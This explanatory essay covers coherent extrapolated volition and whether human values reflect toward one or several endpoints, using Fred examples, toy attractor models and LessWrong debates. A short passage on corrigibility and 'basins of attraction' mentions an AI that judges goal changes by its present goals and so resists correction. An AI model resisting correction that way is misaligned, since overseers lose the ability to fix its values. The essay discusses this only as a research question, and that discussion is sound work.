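# Several possible endpoints for extrapolated human values, and what follows if people already head toward different ones

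## What it means to extrapolate someone's values

Extrapolating someone's values means working out what that person would want after learning more, thinking longer and giving up the values they would reject on reflection. Philosophers have used versions of the idea for more than a century to explain what is good for a person. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (then the Singularity Institute), brought it to the study of AI. The paper suggested that a very capable AI system should work out what everyone alive would want after the same learning and reflection, and act on the wishes they would share, which Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). How many wishes people would share is an open question. One person might reach different values depending on how their reflection went, and people alive today might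 already be heading toward different values.

### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and hands over box A has done what Fred asked, but Fred gets an empty box. We can describe what went wrong in several ways: Fred would have been happier with box B; he will predictably wish he had chosen it; he wanted the box with the diamond and named A only because he guessed wrong; and he would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. So Fred's request is for box A, while his *volition*, meaning what he fundamentally wants rather than what he happens to ask for, is for box B.

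Those descriptions all pick out box B in this case, but they are different tests. A pill that made Fred delighted with an empty box would spare him disappointment without getting him any closer to the diamond. Yudkowsky mainly uses the counterfactual test (change what Fred knows, then see what he chooses), though he later uses predictable regret as a reason for blocking things.

*Extrapolation* is the step from the actual Fred to the Fred who knows better. With the boxes, the step is so short that people skip it and say that Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky then describes a much longer step, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred would need years of teaching, would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and might have to become smarter. Yudkowsky expects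 that if chance events changed the course of this education, the resulting Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. But today's Fred already has some wishes that bear on the matter. For example, even if he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

The result therefore depends heavily on the *extrapolation procedure*, meaning which facts and arguments it introduces, in what order, and with whom the person reflects. Yudkowsky calls this the "dynamic" and points out that the name guarantees nothing, since someone could apply it to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and infers his wishes from the way the leaves move.

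Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal on a reference site about AI alignment, lists three main ways to change the person: giving them more true beliefs, letting them consider more arguments, and giving them better knowledge of themselves, with some added self-control. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. Someone who believes he is campaigning to outlaw green shoes out of goodness might stop if he saw how much bitterness toward their wearers was part of his motive.

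### The 2004 proposal, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines CEV in what he calls poetic terms, as what humanity would wish for under four changes.

*Knew more* is the diamond case: replace a false belief with a true one.

*Thought faster* applies to someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but would see and prefer a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky extends the phrase to include thinking better, for instance with more neurons.

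*Were more the people we wished we were* is harder to explain, so Yudkowsky returns to Fred, who has now decided to murder Steve. Fred says he must stop Steve from hurting people, but examining his mind shows that he hates Steve and is rationalising. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition.

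Facts and extra thinking time mostly correct Fred's beliefs and his choice of means. The Steve case changes what Fred cares about, and that change is justified by something else he cares about. This lets the procedure reach a much wider range of results. Yudkowsky recognizes that a wish to be a better person can make someone's future choices easier to predict, but that if a person has not decided what kind of person to become, millions of later decisions may depend on that choice.

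*Had grown up farther together* means the procedure has to model people living and arguing with each other, rather than extrapolate each person in isolation. People change through contact with others. Yudkowsky wants this partly for accuracy and partly because he thinks some forces in social life make people nicer.

The rest of the definition limits what the AI does with the result. The AI acts where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes add up instead of cancelling out. It leaves options open where humanity's course depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. People's wishes also govern the procedure itself. The AI counts one of Fred's desires only if Fred would want it to count, and the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would prefer a different one. Yudkowsky therefore describes CEV as a starting point for finding out what arrangement people would want, which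 might be a legislature or constitution that involves no extrapolation.

The extrapolation covers all humans now alive and gives the programmers no extra weight. Arbital defends this boundary as simple and as including everyone in the current political process. If it would be right to include animals or the dead, the living could conclude this under extrapolation and include them. Arbital also warns against making CEV the goal of a first attempt at advanced AI, because terms like "know more" are complicated and value-laden. The proposal is only for designers who are extremely confident that they can point an AI at a complicated target.

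### Spread, muddle and distance

An extrapolation procedure can go wrong or give no clear answer, so Yudkowsky proposes three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, for judging how far to trust its result.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow, and no way to predict it more precisely, that person's volition about the banana shows spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. A person is muddled about bananas if they would not want the banana when they got it but would complain indignantly if they didn't get it.

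*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, and whether the extrapolation reached it by firm steps. At short distance, Fred would readily agree once someone explained the result. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before it seemed obvious in hindsight, and Yudkowsky puts the repudiation of Steve's murder here. At long distance, the present Fred would find the result incomprehensible. Yudkowsky wants people to extrapolate each other only over short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

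In Yudkowsky's account, spread can come from quantum randomness, facts that nobody knows, or calculations that are too hard to do. Better prediction would reduce the spread that comes from ignorance, but it wouldn't reduce the spread that exists because a person's reflection really could go either way. Low spread within each person also doesn't show that people agree. Two people could each have a perfectly predictable and consistent volition, close to what they think today, and still want opposite things.

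### How the proposal weighs people

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong disagreement. Coherence rises with how many people agree, how much they care, and how settled their philosophy is. Disagreement lowers it, but muddled disagreement lowers it less. CEV is therefore not a majority vote, and in Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled wish of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Arbital similarly suggests that a small group that cared a great deal about animals could be enough to prevent people from hurting them, since most people would probably gain little from doing so in a world with superintelligent AI.

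The weighing is also deliberately lopsided, in that blocking an action should take less agreement than licensing one. This matters most when the extrapolation runs far from the present. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky doubts that an AI should therefore push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but he thinks it would have a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Distance, muddle and spread weaken the case for "do this" much faster than the case for "don't". If the whole calculation becomes too chaotic, the AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down in an orderly way, instead of guessing.

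Under this scheme, an AI can still act on partial agreement. In Arbital's example, extrapolated humanity agrees that it does not want to be killed by a paperclip-making AI but disagrees about pizza toppings, so the AI should prevent the deaths and not interfere with the toppings.

Holding back is not always the cautious choice, though. If people reached no agreement on whether to protect an unpopular minority, an AI that did nothing would leave the majority free to attack that minority. The percentages are also illustrations. Yudkowsky gives no formula for comparing the strength of one person's wish with another's, so we can't tell when 10% would outweigh 60%.

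He was not sure of the rules himself. Later in the same paper, he says they might suit a world already running on CEV but might not belong in the starting procedure. A rule that forces compromise is very hard to remove, because people would have to compromise on how to remove it, so the programmers' first design could get stuck in place. He left both versions in. The weighing rules seem best read as a statement that he wanted the system to be cautious and give some protection to minorities who care intensely, rather than as a finished method for combining volitions.

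### Forebears in moral philosophy

The closest precursor is John Rawls's *reflective equilibrium*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it, a person starts from considered moral judgments, the ones they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. They look for principles that fit and explain those judgments, and revise judgments and principles against each other until they agree. In the narrow version, the starting judgments change only a little. In the wide version, which Rawls preferred, the person also weighs rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and theories from outside ethics, and can give up any judgment.

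*Ideal-adviser theories* instead use an improved version of the person. Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive the fullest possible criticism by facts and logic. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines an improved version of a person A, called A+, who knows everything about A's body, mind and situation and makes no errors in reasoning. On this account, what is good for A is what A+ would want himself to want if he were about to take A's place. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

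The adviser gives advice instead of choosing for himself because his own needs differ from the person's. crazy88, who co-wrote a LessWrong post comparing these theories with CEV, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. Looking up the session times would be good for that person, but their fully informed self already knows them and has no wish to look. According to the post, ideal-adviser theorists mostly want to define what is good for a person, so their accounts must give a clear answer in every case. CEV extrapolates a person's volition so that an AI can find out what is good for them, and for that purpose some error is acceptable.

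### Why value learning seems to need a target

*Value learning* means having an AI infer what to aim at from evidence about people, such as what they say and choose, instead of giving it a fixed list. The case against the list is that nobody can write it. Muehlhauser and Helm reviewed work in moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics and concluded that human values are complex and hard to specify. Yudkowsky makes the point with a sum. Let a person's values have components $U_1(x)$, $U_2(x)$ and so on up to $U_{245}(x)$, and let the designers write down the ten they can think of. Even if they get those ten nearly right, the AI takes no account of the other 235. It might keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty, because liberty was not on the list. (He adds that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so the sum flatters the list-writers.)

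Learning from people avoids the list but runs into Fred's problem again. In a comment under crazy88's post, Yudkowsky supposes that an AI has watched someone until it can predict their choices accurately. The person reaches for a glass of bleach that they believe is water, and the AI correctly predicts that they will drink it. Intuitively the AI should give them water, but it can't infer that from the prediction alone. It also needs a rule for deriving goals from data about people's choices.

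His suggested rule is to separate what the person values from what they believe, replace their beliefs with the AI's better ones, and run the decision again. This gives the right answer in the bleach example. He concedes that an accurate model of a human would be very messy, and that getting consistent aims out of it would take more than swapping one part for another. Still, extrapolated volition at least looks like the right kind of target, because it treats people's behaviour as evidence of what they would want after extrapolation.

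This assumes that there is one such thing, as Railton noticed in a footnote. We know roughly how a person's desires shift when one belief changes, and a long series of such changes could lead to A+ if their order makes no difference in the end, which Railton called a big "if". Yudkowsky allowed that different starting definitions of volition might fall into different attractors (stable results that draw in whatever starts near them) or might all converge on one endpoint. He didn't mind which, so long as every result was good enough to live in. The number of endpoints matters more for an AI that learns values. If Fred could end up with either of two sets of values depending on which argument he heard first, a complete and accurate picture of Fred today would not settle which set the AI should serve. Does extrapolation have one result, for Fred or for everyone?

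## What an attractor in the space of values is

The word *attractor* comes from dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what happens when you apply a rule to a starting point, then keep applying it to each result. Extrapolation has the same form, since a person reflects, arrives at slightly different values, and reflects again from there. Whether this process has one result, several or none depends on the rule as well as the person. A model with a single number can show most of the possibilities.

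### One person and one number

A *state* describes a person's values at one stage of reflection. An *update rule* $f$ turns the state at one stage into the state at the next, so choosing an extrapolation procedure means choosing $f$. A *fixed point* is a state $x$ that the rule leaves unchanged, so $f(x) = x$. It represents an endpoint, where more reflection of the same kind would not change the person's values.

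AI alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a small example in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*. He imagines someone who believes in both preserving human cultures and individual freedom, and has to reconcile the two. Balancing them is hard, and dropping one would make things easier, but the person would then be unlikely to regain it.

Let $x$ record where this person stands. At −1 they care only about preserving cultures, at 1 only about freedom, and at 0 about both equally. Each round of reflection changes $x$ to

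$$x + 0.5\,(x - x^3).$$

This is a toy rule with no data behind it, but it has the feature Armstrong describes. Whichever value the person leans toward gets stronger until it displaces the other. The fixed points, where $x - x^3 = 0$, are −1, 0 and 1. Someone who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.150, 0.223, 0.328 and 0.475, and reaches 0.998 after eight rounds. Someone who starts at −0.1 moves through the negatives of these numbers toward −1. A person at exactly 0 stays there, but near 0 each round multiplies $x$ by about 1.5, so even a slight lean grows.

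John Milnor's *Attraction and Repulsion* (lecture notes, revised 2001) gives three conditions for a set of states to be attracting. The rule must map the set onto itself, states that start close enough to the set must stay close to it, and every state in some region around the set must approach it in the long run. The points 1 and −1 meet all three conditions, but 0 meets only the first, so it is an endpoint but not an attractor.

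The second condition can fail on its own, as in an example from Milnor. A rule moves every point on a circle clockwise toward a resting place at the top. Every point gets there eventually, but one nudged slightly past the top travels all the way round before it comes back. A person like this would always return to the same values, but one small disturbance could first take them through every other view.

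The whole interval from −1 to 1 also meets the three conditions, although nobody would call it a result of reflection. In a 1985 paper, Milnor gave a definition of an attractor that excludes it. He required that a randomly chosen starting point have some chance of ending up in the set, and that no smaller closed set attract essentially the same starting points. The interval fails the second requirement because its two ends already attract every starting point except 0.

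The *basin* of an attractor is the set of all starting points that lead to it, and a *basin boundary* separates one basin from the next. In the toy model, starting points from just above 0 up to about 1.7 belong to the basin of 1, those from just below 0 down to about −1.7 belong to the basin of −1, and the boundary between them is 0. Further out, the rule overshoots. A person who starts at 2 jumps straight to −1, and so shares an endpoint with someone at −0.1 but not with someone at 1.5. A basin can therefore consist of several separate pieces.

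An attractor is not necessarily a good place to end up. Milnor found that evolutionary biologists objected to the word because it suggested some purpose or force guiding evolution. He replied that the word only describes where typical starting points go. In the toy model, the balanced position at 0 might well be the wisest of the three, but almost nobody would end up there.

Accidents matter most early on. Suppose a persuasive speech lowers $x$ by 0.2. In the first round, $x$ falls from 0.1 to −0.1, and the person ends up at −1. If the speech comes eight rounds later, $x$ falls from 0.998 to 0.798, and the person still returns to 1. Armstrong says the same of long reflection in general, and adds that errors tend to end it too soon, because a process that reaches a stable state by mistake stays there. The person stops when they no longer want to change anything, regardless of what they cared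 about at the start.

One commenter on his post suggested forbidding any step that makes a person's morality simpler, which would rule out both 1 and −1 here. Another pointed out that giving up separate moral rules for different races also makes a person's morality simpler, so the ban would forbid that too.

### Five ways reflection can go

Sometimes every starting point leads to the same place. Three doctors might disagree about prescribing a drug because they have different ideas about its side effects, then agree once they have read the trial. Similarly, repeatedly applying the rule "halve $x$" moves every starting value toward 0. If there is only one attractor, a designer could run the procedure on any one person and get the answer for everybody.

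The culture-and-freedom model has several attractors, so where a person ends up depends on which basin they start in. A better measurement of their present values will usually show which basin that is, unless they are very close to the boundary. But Milnor's notes mention an example, due to Kan, of a smooth rule with two basins so thoroughly intermingled that they can't be separated into regions. If human values were like that, even very precise knowledge of a person's present values might not tell you where they would end up.

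A third possibility is *chaos*, where small differences keep growing and the person never settles. The toy model does this if the person takes bigger steps. With 2 in place of 0.5, if two people start at 0.300 and 0.301, after seven rounds one is at 0.81 and the other at −1.17, and neither stays there. A real person might be like this if their views decided which friends they made, and those friends then changed their views so much that one missed party led to a different life. Yudkowsky accepted that small causes might affect the future in this way, and wrote that the programmers' choices could have a huge impact on humanity's destiny, but so could a bird chirping outside their window.

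Reflection might also cycle or drift. With a step size of 1.2, someone who starts at 0.1 ends up alternating between about 0.73 and 1.14. Similarly, a person might move to the city, miss the quiet, move to the country and miss the company. A stable cycle counts as an attractor because nearby starts approach it, but it contains no endpoint. Drift has no cycle either. For example, the rule $x^2 + 1$ takes 0 to 1, 2, 5, 26 and upward without limit.

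Two commenters on Armstrong's post argued that human values might behave in these ways. Kaj Sotala suggested that values are adaptations to an environment that includes other people, so they will keep changing for as long as society does. He thought we should perhaps ask what process of change we want instead of what final state we want. He may be right, but the history he points to, in which no society's values have yet settled, would look the same if values were converging very slowly. The other commenter imagined someone who makes a series of small improvements to their life, through fame, company or drugs, then compares the result directly with where they began and finds it worse. This person could approve of every step around a loop, so no single scale from worse to better would fit their judgments.

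All these cases use a single procedure. In the fifth, several procedures each give one answer, but the answers differ. Suppose one procedure has Fred reflect alone with a library, and another has him reflect with the people of his village. The first always leads him to value solitude, wherever he starts, and the second always leads him to value company. Each has a single attractor, so a designer who tried only one of them might conclude that Fred's volition was perfectly clear. Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could survey the possible procedures and extrapolate what humane philosophers would think of them, to see if one stood out. But the AI would need a procedure to extrapolate the philosophers, and the recommendation might depend on which one it used.

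A designer with a slightly wrong procedure might get nearly the right answer, or might erase an endpoint that some people would have reached. A theorem in *Attraction and Repulsion* shows that if an attracting set is closed and bounded, a small enough change to the rule cannot make it disappear or become much larger, though it can become much smaller. The theorem does not cover an endpoint that attracts starting points from only one side. Under the rule $2x^2 - x^3$, people who start slightly above 1 settle at 1, and people who start slightly below it fall to 0. If the rule is multiplied by 0.9, the endpoint at 1 vanishes and both groups fall to 0.

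The five can be hard to tell apart. For example, if someone's conclusions depend on which argument they hear first, their reflection might have several attractors or be chaotic, or each order might count as a separate procedure. We could learn more by letting the reflection run longer, or by repeating it from slightly different starting points.

### Two people who influence each other

People also change each other's minds, which is why Yudkowsky's definition asks what we would want if we "had grown up farther together". Take two people who each follow the original rule, with its step size of 0.5, and add a pull toward each other. In every round, each person also moves by

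$$k \times (\text{the average of the two} - \text{their own value}),$$

so that $k = 0$ means no influence and a larger $k$ means more.

| Starting values | Influence $k$ | Where the two people end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.1 | about 0.89 and −0.89 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.2 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.9 and −0.7 | 0.2 | about 0.77 and −0.77 |
| 0.3 and −0.1 | 0.6 | 1 and 1 |
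| 0.1 and −0.3 | 0.6 | −1 and −1 |

With no influence, the first pair ends up at opposite extremes. A little influence makes both more moderate, but they still disagree permanently. With $k = 0.6$, the second person goes from −0.1 to −0.03 to 0.06. Once they are above zero, their own reflection takes them to 1.

Disagreement can last only if $k$ is small. Two people at $a$ and $-a$ stay where they are when $a = \sqrt{1 - 2k}$, because each person's own reflection pushes them outward as hard as the other person pulls them inward. If something shifts both of them slightly in the same direction, the next round multiplies that shift by about $3k$. The shift therefore dies away when $k$ is below $1/3$, returning them to their disagreement, but grows when $k$ is above $1/3$ until both are on the same side. So with weak influence the pair has four attractors, two in which they agree and two in which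 they disagree, and at $k = 0.6$ only the two agreements are left.

"Grown up farther together" can therefore change both the number of endpoints and which one a person reaches. Someone who starts at 0.1 would reach 1 alone, but reaches −1 with someone who starts at −0.3. The person who starts further from zero determines where both end up, although the model contains no arguments or evidence that could make that person right. If extrapolated people end up agreeing, this might show that they found good reasons, or only that the designers let them influence each other a lot.

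A designer has to choose $k$, or something more complicated that serves the same purpose. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to be accurate about social life, which suggests predicting how much people would actually influence each other. But that depends on who meets whom and for how long, and the people in an extrapolation live in conditions that the designers set up. He also doesn't want to include every influence. He suggests that extrapolated humanity might decide that some aren't worth following, such as the search for the most appealing trash-talk TV show. Excluding them may well be wise, but that choice could also move people from one basin to another.

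A commenter on the LessWrong post *CEV* thinks that growing up together only hides the difficulty, because the further you extrapolate people, the harder it is to make their wishes cohere. The commenter would combine people's wishes first and then extrapolate the result. In the toy model, the order changes the result. The average of 0.3 and −0.1 is 0.1, which extrapolates to 1. If you extrapolate first, you get 1 and −1, whose average is 0, an unstable position that neither person reached. Combining first gives a stable answer, but that answer depends entirely on how you add up people's present, unreflective values (0.1 and −0.3 would give −1), and extrapolation was supposed to make us less dependent on those.

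### What the toy model leaves out

Real values have many parts. If someone faced ten conflicts like the one between culture and freedom, and none of them affected the others, their reflection would have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ attractors. Many of these would be close together, differing on one conflict and agreeing on the other nine, so the number of attractors is a poor measure of how much they overlap. Real conflicts presumably do affect each other, so that settling one settles several more, and there could be far fewer attractors. Computer simulations of reflective equilibrium describe each state with more than a single number and can represent some of these connections.

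The model also keeps its update rule fixed, whereas people can change how they reflect. Someone might start trusting their intuitions less, or decide to stop listening to a certain kind of argument. Yudkowsky's proposal also lets people's extrapolated wishes change the extrapolation procedure. We can model such changes by making the rule part of the state. An endpoint then requires that the person no longer wants to change either their values or how they revise them.

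Changing the rule can create endpoints that the original rule didn't have. Suppose the person who started at 0.1 gets to 0.475 and decides that they have thought about it enough. Their step size drops to zero and 0.475 becomes an endpoint, as any other number would have if they had stopped there. One commenter on Armstrong's post describes a similar case, in which a person loses the urge to make their morality consistent. Changing the rule can also stop an endpoint from being an attractor, as happened to 1 and −1 when the step size rose from 0.5 to 1.2. So if a person can revise their own way of reflecting, we would need to know how they would revise it, as well as their values and present method, to tell how many endpoints they have.

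### The question of a broad basin around human values

AI researchers also talk about basins when they ask whether an AI with nearly the right values would correct itself. The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's argument about *corrigible* AI, meaning AI that helps its overseers find and fix its mistakes. If an AI has a slightly distorted copy of its overseer's preferences and only acts on them, the distortion will probably persist in any AI it builds. A corrigible AI would instead help to make a better copy, because its overseer would want one. Designers would then only have to get close enough for the remaining errors to shrink. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a later critique, describes this as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand its faults and fix them. On that description, the engineers correct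 the AI, and the AI only has to let them.

In 2022, Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment and philosophy, asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* whether such a basin also exists. He worried that the overseer might be wrong too. People give too much weight to the ideology of their time, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or change themselves in ways they don't understand. An AI that faithfully helps such a person forms a larger system with them, and that system's values are distorted. For the system to end up with the right values, the person's own errors also have to shrink over time. If a basin makes this happen, it might make other designs work as well, including an AI that tries to learn human values outright, and corrigibility would lose some of its advantage.

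Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, guessed in reply that a broad basin exists if people are careful, but that it is very thin in some directions and thick in others. An AI that looks for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what a mistake is, might remove them faster than it adds new ones. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, since by his generous estimate only three people were working full time on the relevant questions. Other commenters disagreed about what his examples show. One thought that they all involve errors people could check against reality, and that doing so might draw people into the basin. Another called them cases of "being stupid", which people have reason to fix regardless of what they care about, and saw no sign that people's underlying values would change.

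Correcting people's errors reduces their disagreement only to the extent that errors caused it, so it matters whether they disagree because of errors or because of their underlying values.

If one set of values has a broad basin, other sets can have broad basins too. Suppose designers decide human values are at 1 in the toy model, and build an AI that reaches 1 from any starting point between 0.2 and 1.7. The basin around −1 is just as broad, and half of humanity might be in it.

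Arguments for a broad basin usually assume a target. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, a LessWrong post that defends the idea, sets three conditions. The AI must be willing to change its goals, and must not judge the change by its present goals, since by those goals staying the same would always look best. It must care about what people want. And its repeated revisions must make progress overall without leaving the basin, which takes considerable skill at research. The post defines full alignment as making the decisions that people would agree with under roughly the conditions of CEV. It concedes that this may not pick out a single limit, and argues that a clear direction of improvement is enough. But if the directions diverge at some point, the AI is stuck there, like the person at 0, unless it can resolve an ambiguity in its purpose.

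A commenter on Wei Dai's post knows of no way to identify someone's "true values" except as the values that careful reflection robustly converges to. Without such a basin of convergence, the commenter says, true values remain under-defined. If this is right, no fact determines which values are the true ones for a person with two equally good basins.

Anthropic leaves the question open in its 2026 document describing the values it wants its Claude models to have. If there is a true ethics that binds all rational agents, the company hopes Claude will follow it. If there isn't, but humanity's moral traditions would grow toward a privileged "basin of consensus", Claude should be good by that standard. If there is neither, Claude should follow the document's ideals, as people committed to them would refine them. This last option reduces the problem by starting from a narrower set of values, though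 people who start with the same ideals might still refine them in different directions.

Another commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* asked whether a broad basin might contain several stable outcomes. People shape the AI by correcting it, and the AI shapes the society in which the next generation learns what to correct. Even if everyone approved of every step, the commenter would find it "pretty astonishing" if this process could lead to only one stable result over many generations. This is an intuition about complicated feedback, not a proof. As a tie-breaker, the commenter suggests preferring whichever path keeps humans able to survive as hunter-gatherers. That rule would steer people away from a future with electrodes in their pleasure centres, but it couldn't choose between two healthy cultures with different values.

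## Whether one person's reflection has a single endpoint

One person's endpoint should be easier to find than everyone's, because there is nobody else to disagree with. In *The Meaning of Right*, a July 2008 post, Yudkowsky made the meaning of moral words depend on where a person's reflection would lead. He wrote that when he calls something right, the word stands for an enormous computation in his mind, which covers whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and many other questions. He can't write this computation down and doesn't know all of it, and it also includes the arguments that would persuade him if he heard them. He could therefore treat his present values as an approximation to the morality he would have after hearing every argument, "to whatever extent such an extrapolation is coherent".

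Marcello Herreshoff, who later worked with Yudkowsky on the mathematics of self-modifying AI, singled out this sentence in a comment. He was not persuaded that the extrapolation would be coherent even for one person.

### Hearing the arguments in a different order

Herreshoff wrote that human values are "god-shatter, not Peano Arithmetic". The Peano axioms are a short list of assumptions about whole numbers, and their consequences are the same whichever theorem a mathematician proves first. "Godshatter" is Yudkowsky's word for the many separate desires that natural selection left in people, which don't follow from any short list of axioms.

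The objection starts from the fact that people have to hear arguments in some order. According to Herreshoff, that order, and even their mood, could influence which arguments they come to trust. If they then use those arguments to judge the next ones, an early difference will last or grow. Reading the same books in a different order could therefore leave someone with very different values, an example of what Herreshoff called "nasty butterfly effects".

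A small calculation shows how order gets in. Suppose Fred is deciding whether he ought to care about the suffering of fish, and starts at even odds. One argument favours caring by 3 to 1, and another counts against it by 2 to 1. If Fred gives each argument the same weight whenever he hears it, he multiplies the odds:

$$1 \times 3 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{2}.$$

He ends up 60% confident that he ought to care, whichever argument comes first. Now suppose he ignores any argument against the side he already leans toward. If he hears the argument for caring first, his odds move to 3 to 1, or 75%, and stay there. If he hears the other argument first, he ends up at 33%.

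This can happen even if Fred gives unwelcome arguments some weight. Suppose he raises their odds to the power $w$, so that $w = 1$ means full weight and $w = 0$ means none. If he hears the argument for caring first, his final odds are $3 \times (1/2)^w$, which always favour caring. If he hears it last, they are $(1/2) \times 3^w$, which favour caring only if $w$ is above about 0.63. Below that, Fred sides with whichever argument he heard first. Experiments on order effects can help to show whether real people discount arguments this heavily.

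A designer could also run both orders and let the two Freds compare their reasoning. If they agree that it was a mistake to discount an argument because it came late, they can redo the calculation and both arrive at 60%. This works because they disagree about a calculation. It might fail if one Fred had come to care about fish so much that the argument against caring no longer seemed relevant to him, because he might not think he had made a mistake.

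Herreshoff also doubted that anyone could build the improved reasoner without making moral judgments. Parts of the brain sometimes compete to settle a moral dilemma, he wrote, and which part wins might depend on whether the person has just had coffee. A designer can't learn which part ought to win by watching which one wins in the real brain. Herreshoff ended by asking what to do if a moral reasoner who considers all the arguments could reach any of several basins, or if there are no basins.

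Another commenter on *The Meaning of Right* was more hopeful, and expected people's desire for consistency to win out in nearly all practical cases, but described how it could fail. Someone might hold a worldview that rejects all the evidence against it, so that every small step away from it increases their inner conflict. More reflection of the same kind would then keep them where they are, even if a very different worldview would give them less conflict overall.

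### Mistakes by the person's own standards

A person would disown some of the differences between two runs of reflection. Yudkowsky imagines taking a pill that makes him want to kill people. He says the pill would not make killing right, because "right" refers to the computation he has now, which depends on whether anyone died. The pill would only mean that something other than morality was controlling his actions. He also says the computation includes what counts as an argument, so a person's own standards can exclude some influences. Most people would probably agree that a cup of coffee shouldn't decide whether they think murder is wrong. A designer could respect this by repeating the extrapolation in many moods and discarding whatever varied with the mood.

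In a later post in the same series, Yudkowsky lists ways in which a man called Bob could be mistaken when he says that abortion is wrong. Bob might have a false belief about what a fetus can perceive. He might have formed his idea of a person while confused about consciousness. He might reject his religious upbringing as an influence on his morals without noticing that it still tips the balance in his moral judgments. Or he might believe that God's word settles moral questions, a belief he would drop if he knew more about the universe. If two runs of Bob's reflection differ only because one kept a mistake like these, the mistaken result is not really an endpoint, since more reflection would correct the mistake.

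This reply deals with much of what Herreshoff describes, but it requires a way to tell pills from arguments. A novel, a friendship or a year in a monastery can change what someone cares about without giving them a premise they could write down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause. If she knew that her feelings came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and to fit in, she would reject them. But someone else with the same history might say that they found the cause through their friend and now love it for its own sake. Neither of them has made an obvious mistake, yet the same self-knowledge leads them to different values.

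The standards a person uses to correct his values can also depend on the path his thinking has taken. Bob thinks his religious upbringing distorts his judgment. If he had kept his faith, he might have thought instead that the secular friends who tried to talk him out of it were distorting his judgment. Each version of Bob would then correct the other's values while properly applying his own standards.

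### Heat in the mouth

Correcting a mistake can also leave a person with several ways to go on. A LessWrong commenter describes someone who values the feeling of heat in their mouth and does not know that it can come from either temperature or spiciness. Once they learn that these are different things, they could value temperature, spiciness, both or neither. "Both" could itself mean that either one is enough or that they want the two together. The choice affects what they would want to eat:

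| What the person now values | Hot soup | Cold chilli salsa | Hot curry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature | Yes | No | Yes |
| Spiciness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Either one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only the two together | No | No | Yes |
| Neither | No | No | No |

More facts might not settle the question. The person could learn that the substance that makes chillies hot acts on a nerve receptor that also responds to high temperatures. One person might take this as a reason to value both kinds of heat, because they had liked the feeling all along. Another might decide that chillies had been fooling them. They could also ask which value they would have acquired if they had known the difference as a child, but the answer might depend on what their family cooked.

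The commenter thinks this is up to the person, who might pick one of the options, or ask for several extrapolations and give each a percentage, such as 70% for temperature and 30% for spiciness. In the commenter's view, the person's wishes about how to be extrapolated determine the result, and nobody else has a choice to make.

The same thing could happen to Bob's idea of a person. Once he understood consciousness better, he might drop the old idea and have to choose whether a person is something that can feel pain, something that can make plans, or a living human. Yudkowsky is right that Bob's old view contained a mistake, but correcting it does not settle which idea should replace it.

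### No standard way to improve someone

A full extrapolation makes a person far smarter and better informed, but Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues that there is no canonical way to scale a human up. Suppose a designer wants to extrapolate the values of a man named Fred. The designer could give him a larger memory, faster thinking, better abstract reasoning or more sensitivity to other people's feelings, and any of these could count as making him smarter. But better abstract reasoning might lead Fred to care more about general principles, while more sensitivity might lead him to care more about the people he knows, so a designer who chooses between them is partly choosing Fred's values.

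Designers also have to decide what they are improving. Charlie Steiner, who writes about value learning, asks which atoms count as part of the person, and what to do if the person says different things at different times. Wei Dai points out that people with different life experiences become different people with different values. If designers tried to learn Fred's values by placing him in a series of virtual environments with false memories of how he got there, they might end up studying several Freds.

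Yudkowsky handles the glass of bleach by replacing a person's false beliefs and keeping their values, which requires a designer to know which are beliefs and which are values. Armstrong has argued that behaviour alone can't show this. Someone who drinks from the glass may want water and think the glass contains it, or may want bleach and know that the glass contains bleach. To tell these apart, an observer has to assume something about what the person believes or how rational they are. Christiano found that even a designer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in every situation would have great difficulty working out roughly what the person wants.

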